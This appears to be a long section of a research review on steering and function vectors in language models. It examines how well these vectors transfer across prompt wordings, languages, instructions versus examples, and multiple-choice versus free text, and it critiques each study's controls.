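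Finally, the steered prompts are always open-ended. A multiple-choice version could give examples of both relations, then ask about "salty" with "sweet", "salé" and two unrelated words as lettered options in random order. An antonym vector should then shift probability from the letter for "salé" to the letter for "sweet". A vector that only made brackets or letters more likely wouldn't do this, because the correct letter would change between prompts. The model also couldn't find the answer by picking the only related word, since two options would be related to "salty".

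## Do vectors transfer across wordings and languages?

Steering vectors often keep their effect when the format changes less than it does in a switch to multiple choice. Nadaf took vectors from prompts with one wording, added them to prompts with another, and found that accuracy hardly fell. Two other groups report vectors that work across languages. These results are the main evidence that steering vectors can encode abstract relations. The evidence is weaker if the old and new prompts share a template or if the new prompt already states the relation, because either could explain the transfer.

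### Eight wordings for each task

Nadaf used 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals and country capitals, and wrote eight templates for each, two in each of four styles. The antonym templates include "antonym(X) =" (symbolic), "The opposite of X is" (natural), "What word means the opposite of X?" (question) and "Given the word X, the antonym is" (formal). The vector from each template was tested on the other seven, which gives 56 pairs per task and 672 per model. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, giving 4,032 pairs in total. Unlike the 2023 transfer tests, this design varies both the prompts that supply the vector and the prompts that receive it.

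Nadaf calls these function vectors, but in this report's terms they are mean-difference vectors. Each one is the average last-token activation on 15 prompts with five worked examples each, minus the average on the same 15 queries with no examples. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first few tokens the model generates, usually the first five.

The table gives accuracies for the base version of Llama. It leaves out three tasks on which the vectors failed even with their own templates.

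| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector, same template | Vector, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Object to colour | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
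| Upper case | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.357 | 0.340 |

Antonym vectors worked as well on other templates as on the ones they came from. Translation into Spanish had the largest drop, from 0.833 to 0.656. Nadaf attributes it to a few templates that yielded weak vectors, but the scores for individual templates only partly support this. When steered with their own vectors, seven of the eight Spanish templates reached at least 0.72. The eighth, "translate_es(X) =", stayed at 0.56, the level without steering.

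Nadaf found no significant difference in any of the six models between transfer within a template style and transfer across styles. In the same Llama model, transfer averaged 0.424 between templates of the same style and 0.438 between templates of different styles. A large effect of style is unlikely, because no model did better within a style than across styles. A small effect could have gone undetected, especially as each template has only one partner in its own style.

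### What the template already tells the model

Every template names its task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so the vector doesn't have to supply the relation. Accuracy with a vector should therefore be compared with accuracy on the same prompts without one. For some tasks, this comparison changes how well the vectors appear to transfer. Antonym vectors added about 0.28 to accuracy both on their own templates and on the others. The Spanish vectors added 0.27 on their own templates but only 0.10 on the others, losing almost two-thirds of their benefit, although raw accuracy fell by only about a fifth.

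For capitals, by contrast, the vector raised the score on other templates from 0.08 to 0.63, but it is less clear what the vector contributed. Given five examples about other countries, the model reached 0.84, so it knew most of the capitals, and the template already specified that the answer was a capital. The bare prompt may not have made clear what form the answer should take. A base model could continue "The capital of France is" with "one of the most visited cities", which would score zero because "Paris" isn't in the first five tokens. Antonyms in the base version of Mistral suggest the same thing. Mistral presumably knows what "opposite" means, yet it scored 0.02 without a vector and 0.74 with one, on templates where Llama scored 0.46 without one.

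The extraction method adds to this doubt. The prompts that Nadaf subtracts also name the relation. Subtracting them cancels most of the template, but it may also cancel much of what the model inferred about the relation from the template. The remainder is what the five examples add, which could be "answer with one word" as easily as "give the opposite".

One of the vectors seems to contain the form of the answer. Nadaf multiplied each vector by the matrix that a model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, to see which tokens scored highest. For most vectors these were meaningless fragments, even when the vector steered the model with over 90 percent accuracy. In the Llama base model, however, about 82 percent of the top tokens for the first-letter vector were single characters. Nadaf takes the fragments as a sign that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather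 than answers. That may be right, but an instruction can also concern format, such as "reply with a single word".

Nadaf doesn't report adding the plural vector to antonym templates, or adding a random vector of the same length. These controls matter more than usual here because each steered score is the best from many combinations of layer and strength, while the unsteered score involves no such selection. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a random vector can work about as well as one from another language. It steered a model on maths problems in 12 languages, using a vector for each language. Accuracy averaged 65.9 percent with a language's own vector, 63.6 percent with the nearest language's vector, 62.4 percent with a random vector and 62.1 percent with the most distant language's vector.

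There is better evidence that antonym vectors can supply the relation themselves. Todd and colleagues' antonym function vector made the model produce antonyms after a sentence that asked for a synonym. Nadaf's templates would allow the same test on a larger scale. If an antonym vector from "antonym(X) =" made the model complete "A synonym for hot is" with "cold", the relation would have to come from the vector, and the vector would have transferred to a different wording.

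### Why function vectors can still be nearly orthogonal

Nadaf's vectors transfer almost fully between templates, while Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between question types. These results are compatible because Nadaf subtracts prompts in the same template, which removes the part of a vector that depends only on the format, and a function vector keeps that part.

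Nadaf's templates also differ much less in format. None is multiple-choice, so none of the 4,032 pairs tests transfer between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, whose function vectors differ. Every template is a single line of English or code-like notation that calls for a short answer. Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors were very similar across open-ended prompts. We would therefore expect transfer between Nadaf's templates to succeed if each vector held a relation plus a format, but also if each held a relation-in-a-format, provided "open-ended English" counts as one format. To separate the two hypotheses, Nadaf's method would need a multiple-choice template for each task, with the baseline taken from multiple-choice prompts without examples.

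### Does cosine similarity predict transfer?

The two studies also measure different things. Nadaf measures the effects of vectors, while the function-vector comparison measures their directions. This difference matters because vectors with similar directions did not reliably transfer better in Nadaf's tests. When Nadaf predicted the accuracy of each transfer, the average accuracy for the task explained between 40 and 59 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. An earlier study by Nadaf, with three tasks and one model, had found a correlation of −0.57 between similarity and transfer. The later study, with 12 tasks, found correlations between −0.20 and 0.13.

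The test may understate how well cosine similarity predicts transfer. Judging by the sample sizes, each pair of templates is counted once for every layer tested, so the 672 pairs become 10,752 data points in Llama and Mistral. A vector added in the last layers usually has little effect, whatever its direction. The task averages don't account for this difference between layers, which could hide a correlation in the layers where steering works. The overall figure also combines tasks with different correlations. For object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59.

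Still, other work also finds that cosine similarity is a poor guide. Braun's vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in very different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their agreement on individual prompts varied much more, and the effects of some pairs were anti-correlated. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect but help with different prompts. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that transfer between eight tasks had a correlation of 0.31 with the similarity of their activations and almost none (−0.05) with the similarity of their surface features. Each of its 56 task pairs had only ten test prompts, so these correlations are rough.

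Cosine similarity has been better at distinguishing directions for different kinds of task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) took a direction associated with correct answers on ARC, a set of science questions, and applied it to other tests. In Qwen and Gemma models, the direction improved accuracy on all the factual multiple-choice tests, including gains of 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points on world history. It had almost no effect on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whose own direction was only weakly aligned with ARC's. It reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The paper reports that the cosine similarities predicted this pattern.

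*Steering Geometry* (2026) also links geometry to transfer, for vectors that steer towards human values such as those in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Across seven steering methods and two models, transfer between values had a correlation of 0.84 with a measure of how faithfully a method's vectors matched the geometry of the values, and 0.78 with the gain in accuracy on the target value. With 14 data points, the difference between these correlations means little. The geometric measure also describes a whole set of vectors, so it can't predict whether a particular vector will transfer.

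Cosine similarity looks more promising as a measure of how consistent the extraction data is, which requires no second vector. A mean-difference vector averages many differences between activations, and these can point in similar or different directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the average cosine similarity of these differences predicted how large and how reliable the vector's effect would be.

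Nadaf recommends judging a vector by how well it works on its own template, because this had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on other templates. But the source and target templates always share a task, so part of this correlation may come from some tasks being easier than others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) separated the effects of source and target while steering models to write reasoning that more honestly reflects what influenced their answers. A vector's effect in its source setting barely predicted its effect elsewhere (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22). The best predictor was how easily a vector from the target setting could steer that setting (0.87 and 0.97). If Nadaf's prompts behave the same way, good transfer may only mean that the target prompts are easy to steer. Comparing templates within a single task would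 show whether the source or the target matters more.

Cosine similarity therefore seems useful for distinguishing tasks that require different behavior from a model, but much less useful for comparing vectors for the same task. Open-ended and multiple-choice function vectors are for the same task, so their near-orthogonality alone doesn't show that one couldn't replace the other.

### Translating into languages the vector never saw

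Nadaf's hardest case was Spanish translation, though the templates for it all named the target language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) studied translation without naming the target language. They made function vectors, in the sense used here, from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added each vector to prompts that contained an English word and no examples, then measured how far the first token of the correct translation rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. They did this for translations into ten languages, including Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

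Steering raised the probability of the correct token in all ten languages, whichever vector was used. The gains were largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where that probability started lowest and had the most room to rise. For "password", steering Llama 3.2 3B raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points, and of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words by about half a point each. So the vectors contain something more general than a mapping from English to one language.

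Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in a translation's rank doesn't mean the model will produce it. A token that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place will still almost never appear in the output. The model also couldn't have translated into all ten languages at once, because only one token can come next. The experiment shows that the vector makes translations more likely in general, but not that a vector from French examples would make the model translate into Russian when someone wanted Russian. Adding the French vector to a prompt that names Russian, or that contains one Russian example, would test this directly.

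It's also uncertain whether the relation is "translate". For "spoon", the tokens that gained most in Gemma 2 2B include the Russian, Portuguese and Spanish words, but also the English "ladle", "shovel" and "teaspoon". A vector for "name this thing, in any language" would produce a list like this, and might work equally well on synonyms. Todd's English-to-French, German and Spanish prompts also share a layout and English inputs, so the three vectors would share those features even if they didn't encode translation. The shared layout can't explain why Russian translations gain, but it could contribute to the similarity between the vectors.

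Laiyk and colleagues support their account by comparing the ten attention heads with the highest patching effects in each of three translation directions. All three directions shared eight of these heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. These models have hundreds of heads, so chance would produce far less overlap. But the same heads can carry different information in different prompts, as Opiełka and colleagues found for the three heads that mattered in every format. Function-vector heads also tend to contribute to many tasks, so a comparison with the top ten heads for antonyms would show how much of the overlap is specific to translation.

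Removing the vector gives stronger evidence. The researchers subtracted the component of each activation along the vector's direction:

h′ = h − α(h · u)u

Here u is the vector scaled to length 1, and α = 1 removes the component completely. Removing the component pushed correct translations down the ranking, including those in languages the vector didn't come from, so the models seem to use this direction when they process the prompt. On 11 standard benchmarks, accuracy mostly changed by no more than two points, and the largest drop was three, which rules out general damage to the model. But these are mainly question-answering and reasoning tests, and none requires the model to turn one word into another. Tasks that do, such as producing antonyms or plurals, would better test whether the direction is specific to translation.

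### Emotions in five languages

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* compared function vectors for the same task on text in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The task was to label a sentence with the emotions it expresses, such as anger or joy. Vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B.

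The shared template could explain most of this similarity. In the German prompts that the paper prints, only the sentence is in German, while the instruction, headings and emotion labels are in English, so the model also answers in English. The researchers also chose the heads once, on a separate task of picking a word out of a prompt, and the emotion prompts resemble that task because they list the possible labels. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors had an average similarity of 0.90 within one format type, even though most pairs came from prompts illustrating different relations, so 0.94 for the same task in the same template isn't remarkable. Comparing the emotion vectors with vectors for a second task in the same template, such as labelling the topic of each sentence, would show how much of the similarity has to do with emotions.

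The steering results are more convincing than the similarities. The researchers wrote deliberately misleading prompts that gave no instruction and listed colours and nations as well as emotions before the sentence. Without a steering vector, the model sometimes answered "yellow". The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, which range from 0 to 100 and account for both missed and wrongly assigned emotions.

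| Language of the sentence | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 48.6 | 45.4 to 50.2 |
| German | 0.5 | 35.6 | 36.2 to 39.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 to 42.7 |
| Spanish | 8.0 | 54.0 | 49.4 to 53.9 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 64.6 | 57.8 to 60.3 |

In this case, the steered model scored higher on misleading prompts in every language than the unsteered model did on prompts with a proper instruction, so it was often naming the right emotion and not just any emotion. Matching the vector's language to the sentence's made little difference. In German, all four foreign vectors did better than the German one. In Llama, the Russian vector was the best for all five languages on the misleading prompts, which suggests that some vectors were better made than others.

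But the vector may encode only the instruction "choose from the list of emotions", while the model works out what the sentence means without the vector's help. Such a vector would work in every language here because the list is always the same English words. Research on sentiment vectors suggests that models differ in how much they share between languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared vectors pooled from several languages with vectors from one language, across 11 target languages. Pooling helped Gemma 3, especially in languages with little training data such as Hausa and Sundanese, but reduced Qwen 3's performance by more than 5 percent.

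### The language of the text and the language of the answer

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier result that antonym function vectors from French prompts made larger models give French antonyms when English ones were correct. The results could both be true if function vectors encode the language of the answers in their source prompts, but largely not the language of the input text. The emotion prompts always had English answers, so their vectors could be similar across languages and work in all of them. The French antonym prompts had French answers, which would explain why their vectors made models answer in French.

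The translation vectors fit this account if they encode something fairly general about the answer's language, closer to "not English" than to "French". Opiełka and colleagues' Spanish vectors also pushed models towards French. Information about the answer's language is part of the task in a translation test, so it looks like abstraction there, but it counts as leftover format in an antonym test.

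Model size complicates the comparison, because the French pull was negligible in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and neither cross-lingual study used a larger one. A good test would be to run the emotion task on a 70-billion-parameter model, with the labels in the German prompts changed from "anger", "fear" and "joy" to "Wut", "Angst" and "Freude". If the answer's language is what matters, the resulting vectors should be less similar to the English vectors than those from German sentences with English labels are. They should also push the model towards German labels when an English prompt lists the labels in both languages.

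## Do instructions and examples produce the same task representation?

A user who wants opposites can give a model a few pairs, such as hot and cold, or write an instruction, such as "Create an opposing term". Both methods worked equally well in tests by Davidson and colleagues on about 50 tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 85 percent accuracy with either ten examples or the five best instructions for each task. But two research groups reached different conclusions about whether the model represents the task the same way in both cases. Davidson's group found that examples and instructions mostly rely on different attention heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found heads whose outputs describe the task in words, and most of these heads respond to both kinds of prompt.

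### Function vectors from instructions

Finding function-vector heads requires corrupted prompts, which researchers normally make by shuffling the answers among the examples. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text of similar length and probability that gives no information about the task. They used three kinds of replacement, shown below for the instruction "Create an opposing term".

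| Replacement | How they chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Sampled one at a time, each about as probable as the matching token in the instruction | Success bearings line example |
| Real text | Taken from Wikipedia passages | In normal gas exchange |
| Another task's instruction | Taken from the instructions for the other tasks | Provide the plural version |

Matching the probability matters because some heads might respond to how surprising a text is. The rest of the procedure is the same as for examples. The researchers had Llama 3.1 405B write the instructions, averaged each head's effect over the three replacements, and summed the average outputs of the top 20 heads.

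In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent when the prompt contained only a query. They were much less effective in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and in prompts with shuffled examples.

### Few shared heads

The top 20 attention heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Davidson and colleagues accurately describe the two sets as mostly distinct, but they overlap far more than they would by chance. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 heads on average in the smaller model and 0.4 in the larger one. Even if all the heads came from the same third of the layers, the expected overlap would be only 1.8 and 1.2.

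The top 20 heads may also understate how much the two kinds of prompt share. The effects of instructions are spread over more heads, and when many heads have similar small effects, which of them make the top 20 is partly arbitrary. In the two Llama sizes, the top ten heads for examples had average effects 2.7 to 6.5 times as large as the top ten for instructions, and the gap narrowed when the researchers included more heads.

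The corrupted prompts also differ in whether they indicate that there is a task. Shuffled examples still show that the model should answer one word with another, so patching them mainly finds heads that carry information about the particular task. Random tokens and Wikipedia text don't indicate any task. The researchers note that these replacements help find heads that signal the existence of a task, while another task's instruction helps find heads specific to this one. Some of the instruction heads may therefore signal only that a task exists, and the example procedure would screen those out. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the top heads did not differ greatly between replacements. Still, the fairest comparison would use only other tasks' instructions as replacements.

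For the heads that appear in both rankings, outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples, though the similarity between instructions and examples increased in later layers. These are raw outputs, so a large component from the format could hide a shared component from the task. With about 50 tasks, the data would be well suited to centring by format, which means subtracting each format's mean output.

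### Adding both vectors

If the two vectors contain different information, adding both should work better than adding either one. It did in three of the four main models; the exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen layer seems to have been a poor one. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. This sometimes worked about as well as adding both, or better. The advantage of two different vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layers, and when they tested example vectors on prompts without examples and instruction vectors on prompts with shuffled examples. The gain from adding both is therefore only modest evidence that the vectors contain different information.

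Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, avoided the problem of strength by averaging the vectors instead of adding them. They tested models that accept both images and text on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They took the whole activation at the last token of a text prompt and overwrote the activation in an image-only prompt with it. In Idefics2, vectors from a single instruction worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and the average of the two improved on the example vectors by 18 percent.

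An average can't be longer than the longer of the two vectors, so greater length doesn't explain this gain. But averaging can reduce noise even when two vectors encode the same thing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives a general definition of the task while the examples clarify the form of the answer. This fits their decision to ignore capitalisation when scoring this experiment, because they considered it hard to convey in an instruction.

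They conclude that the task vector is invariant to format and modality (text or image). The evidence for modality is stronger because vectors from text examples and image examples cluster by task. The evidence for instructions is mainly that their vectors work well, but quite different vectors can work equally well.

### Combining heads from one format with outputs from the other

Davidson and colleagues also made mixed function vectors by choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones, but in most cases, combining instruction heads with outputs from example prompts caused a smaller drop in performance than combining example heads with outputs from instruction prompts. The researchers concluded that models follow instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from examples,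 while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. As further support, they reported the average patching effect of each set of heads with each kind of prompt, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Model | Example prompts: example heads | Example prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
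| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In all four models, the instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than the example heads have on instruction prompts (0.29 versus 0.18 in Llama 3.2 3B). But the best heads for example prompts also have much larger effects than the best heads for instruction prompts, so it makes sense to measure each effect as a percentage of the best effect for that kind of prompt. The asymmetry then reverses in all four models. Instruction heads achieve 16 to 25 percent of the best effect on example prompts, while example heads achieve 28 to 50 percent of the best effect on instruction prompts.

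The researchers argue that larger effects in example prompts can't explain their result, because the median effect over all the model's heads is higher for instructions. The higher median rules out a general increase in example prompts, but not large effects concentrated in a few heads. The steering results with mixed vectors don't depend on this calculation, but they could instead arise because outputs from example prompts make better vectors whichever heads they come from.

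Training provides better evidence that models learn to use examples before instructions. In OLMo 2, example vectors worked well at every stage of training, while instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. Yet instruction vectors from fully trained versions of models substantially improved the accuracy of three base models. Those base models could apparently use the information in the vectors, even though the vectors they produced from instructions were less effective.

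### Heads whose outputs describe the task

Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why models are so sensitive to the wording of a prompt. On the same set of antonym questions, Llama 3.1 8B could be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another. The researchers looked for a common mechanism by converting the output of each head directly into token scores, as Nadaf did with steering vectors. This technique is called the logit lens. Some heads favoured words that described the task instead of words that answered the question. The researchers call these lexical task heads and identify them with a simple rule:

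1. Write a list of terms that describe the task. The list for antonyms includes "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse".
2. Run the model on prompts that it answers correctly, and find the ten highest-scoring tokens for each head on each prompt.
3. Count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of those ten tokens is on the list.
4. Call it a lexical task head for that task and prompting style if it is active on at least 10 percent of the prompts.

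In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top tokens of one head in layer 13 include "opposite" when the prompt asks for an antonym. When the prompt only gives examples of antonyms, they include "reverse" and "opposite". When the examples are plurals, the same head's top token is "multiple". So the head's output depends on the task, and its top tokens don't have to appear in the prompt.

Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 percent of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and examples. In the same model, Davidson's group found only 4 of 20 function-vector heads in common.

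### Is the rule too lenient?

A head would almost never satisfy the rule by chance. If a list has 20 terms and the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, ten random tokens would include a match about 0.16 percent of the time. But very different heads can satisfy the rule. A head that matched the list on 95 percent of instruction prompts and 11 percent of example prompts would count as shared, although it would rarely describe the task in response to examples. Comparing the two percentages for each head would better show how much the prompting styles have in common.

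Instructions also tend to contain the words on the list. All six instructions for capitals include "capital", a listed term, so a head that copied the word from the prompt would pass. Antonyms are a better test because only one of the six instructions contains "opposite" and "antonym" isn't on the list, so a head usually has to do more than copy.

Copying could inflate the 73 percent, but only because of the 10 percent threshold. A head that only copies would pass for instructions but normally fail for examples, which would lower the overlap. With the threshold, it counts as shared even if it matches the list only occasionally in example prompts. For the task of naming the country where a park is located, one head's top tokens included "national", "federal" and "nation". "Nation" is on the list, but the head may have been copying from the example prompts, which are full of names like "Hirkan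 National Park".

Yang and colleagues tested their rule by varying the number of matching tokens required, the number of top tokens examined and the percentage of prompts. Stricter settings left fewer heads. This check didn't measure the overlap between styles, so it doesn't show whether the 73 percent figure would hold under a stricter rule. They also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI write new lists of terms and found comparable heads using them, so the results don't depend heavily on the researchers' choice of words.

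### Can the model use these descriptions?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads affect the model's answers by averaging their outputs over one kind of prompt, scaling up the averages and patching them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly without the patch. The patches recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task. The researchers patched the same heads in every case, and outputs from examples and from several differently worded instructions had similar effects. This is stronger evidence for a shared representation than the 73 percent overlap, because the test compares the effects of the heads' outputs as well as which heads pass the rule.

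The scaling can take the heads well beyond their normal activity. In one test, the researchers gave the model a JavaScript problem and patched the heads associated with Python. The model still wrote JavaScript at normal strength, switched to Python at six times that strength, and only repeated the word "Python" at ten times. A vector that encoded only the word "Python" might have much the same effect.

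It is also unclear whether the heads represent a relation or only the kind of answer. For 11 of the 17 tasks, the listed terms name a type of answer, such as a city, a company, a sport or a word in French. "City" doesn't distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. Luo and colleagues had decoded similar words from their task vectors, with "headquarters" and "cities" for capitals and "currency" for currencies. Todd's group had also found that function vectors often encode the set of possible answers.

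As a control, Yang and colleagues patched in outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, and did not get the same effect. But currencies and capitals are different kinds of answer, so the heads could be carrying only the answer type, "city". A better control would patch outputs from prompts about largest cities into the query "Australia:". If the model then answered "Sydney", but answered "Canberra" when given outputs from prompts about capitals, the heads would have to carry more than the answer type.

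The remaining six tasks are antonyms, synonyms, plurals, past tense, and the next and previous items in a sequence. Antonyms and synonyms provide the clearest evidence for a relation, because their answers are similar kinds of word and differ only in how they relate to the input word.

### Weak signals and competing tasks

Yang and colleagues use lexical heads to explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that the model answered correctly tended to activate more of these heads, and more strongly. This correlation may partly result from the method, because the researchers used correct answers to identify the heads. However, strengthening the heads' outputs also corrected the model's answers to some prompts that had failed. It also led more of the model's "retrieval heads" (heads whose top tokens include the answer itself) to favour the right answer. In 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples to a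 prompt increased the number or strength of active lexical heads along with accuracy.

In other failures, the prompt activates a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, and its query was the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was the car's maker, Dodge, but the model output "America". The missile example was ambiguous because North Korea could be the missile's producer or its country of origin. Prompts with this example activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more than prompts with clear examples.

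The result was more extreme in a test where the model had to pick the even number from each pair. It was right 94 percent of the time when the examples were unambiguous, but accuracy fell to zero when the even number also came first in every example. This is not clearly a failure, since "pick the first number" fits those examples just as well. The lexical heads did change, however, with fewer of them active for "even" and more for "first".

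### Why both results can be right

Davidson and colleagues rank heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues select them by the words in their output. A head can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose one head has a large effect only with examples, another has a large effect only with instructions, and ten others produce the word "opposite" with both but have little effect individually. Ranking by effect would show no overlap between the heads selected for the two kinds of prompt, while selecting by words would show complete overlap.

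In an appendix, Yang's group compares lexical heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and describes the sets as "largely disjoint". The function-vector ranking patches one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only as a group, while Yang's patches restore and amplify a whole set of heads at once.

Another difference is that function-vector heads are selected by their average effect across many tasks, whereas each task has its own lexical heads. A head that produces "French" might be important for translation into French but have little effect on most of Davidson's 50 tasks, so its average would be low. Ranking heads by their effect on each task separately would show whether this explains part of the disagreement. If it does, some lexical heads should move into the top 20 for their own tasks, and the overlap between instructions and examples should rise.

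Both groups allow that the model may have task representations they did not find. Davidson and colleagues write that their methods found no common representation, but that they can't prove none exists. Yang and colleagues describe lexical heads as a partial mechanism and note that the logit lens would miss a task representation that doesn't correspond to words. The concept-vector heads, which Opiełka's group chose because they group prompts by relation, are another candidate for a shared representation, but that group tested them only on prompts with examples.

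## Do multiple-choice steering vectors change behaviour in free text?

People who steer models usually want to change behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal in ordinary conversation, but they often make the vectors from multiple-choice questions. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that whether such vectors work in free text depends on the behaviour. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but it could only lower refusal. The hallucination score went up whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it.

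### Subtracting one answer letter from another

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It starts from questions with two lettered options, one of which shows the behaviour. In Braun's example for "myopic reward", a preference for small immediate rewards, the options are (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now.

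1. Write the prompt twice, once ending in "Answer: (B" and once in "Answer: (A".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the residual stream at the final letter, in one layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the far-sighted answer from the activation for the short-sighted one.
4. Average these differences over hundreds of questions.
5. To steer, add the average at every position after the prompt, multiplied by a chosen strength.

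The result is a mean-difference vector. Both versions of a prompt are identical up to the last letter, so the subtraction cancels whatever the model represents in the same way for both answers, including most of the layout. The vector keeps anything that depends on the last letter, including the letter itself. It also captures the behaviour, but only if the model attends to the option's text while processing the letter.

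The subtraction also does not remove any interaction between behaviour and format. If the model represents "picked the short-sighted option" differently from "is being short-sighted", the vector will contain the first, which may be of little use in a conversation with no options to pick from.

### When the vector contains the letter

Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part for the question, a part for the letter and a part for the behaviour. Let b be the difference between the behaviour and its opposite, and d the difference between "A" and "B". A pair whose target answer is (A) gives b + d, and a pair whose target is (B) gives b − d. If a proportion p of the pairs have (A) as the target, the vector is

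v = p(b + d) + (1 − p)(b − d) = b + (2p − 1)d

If (A) is the target in 70 percent of pairs, the vector contains a letter part, 0.4d, as well as the behaviour part, b. If d is five times as long as b, the letter part is twice as long as the behaviour part. The vector could still do well on test questions with the same imbalance, because pushing towards "A" pushes towards the target 70 percent of the time. Free text has no letter to choose, so the letter part would be useless there at best.

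If the option showing the behaviour is labelled (A) and (B) equally often, 2p − 1 is zero and the letter part disappears. Choosing the letters at random removes it only approximately. With 250 pairs, the number Braun used, the remainder would typically be about 0.06d. Even exact balancing removes the letter part completely only if d is the same for both kinds of pair. If the model represents the letters differently depending on which option shows the behaviour, the vector can still contain some information about them.

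### Letter effects after balancing

Letters can still matter after balancing, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and randomised which letter showed the behaviour. Some datasets had "Yes" and "No" as the options, and they randomised those as well. They then measured how much the target answer's lead over the other answer grew as they increased the steering strength. (The lead is the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

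Steering often worked much better when the target answer had a particular letter, which varied between datasets. It was "B" in a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals and "A" in one about self-awareness. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". Steering also moved many individual answers the wrong way, almost half of them in several datasets. Tan and colleagues suggest that these vectors encode incidental features, such as the answer's letter, instead of the intended behaviour.

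Their results could also arise if the vector doesn't encode the answer letter. If a vector raises the target's lead by 3 when the target is "B" and by 1 when it is "A", it could be pushing by 2 towards the behaviour and by 1 towards "B". Or it could contain no letter, and the model could respond more to it when the target is "B". Adding the vector to unrelated questions, such as arithmetic with lettered answers, would help to distinguish these explanations. If "B" became more likely there too, the vector would be pushing towards the letter.

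Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions because they found it hard to measure steering objectively in free text. They relied on earlier findings, including those in the original paper on contrastive activation addition, that a model's tendencies in the two settings generally agree. But according to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), that paper found only limited transfer to free text.

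### Do other prompts make more reliable vectors?

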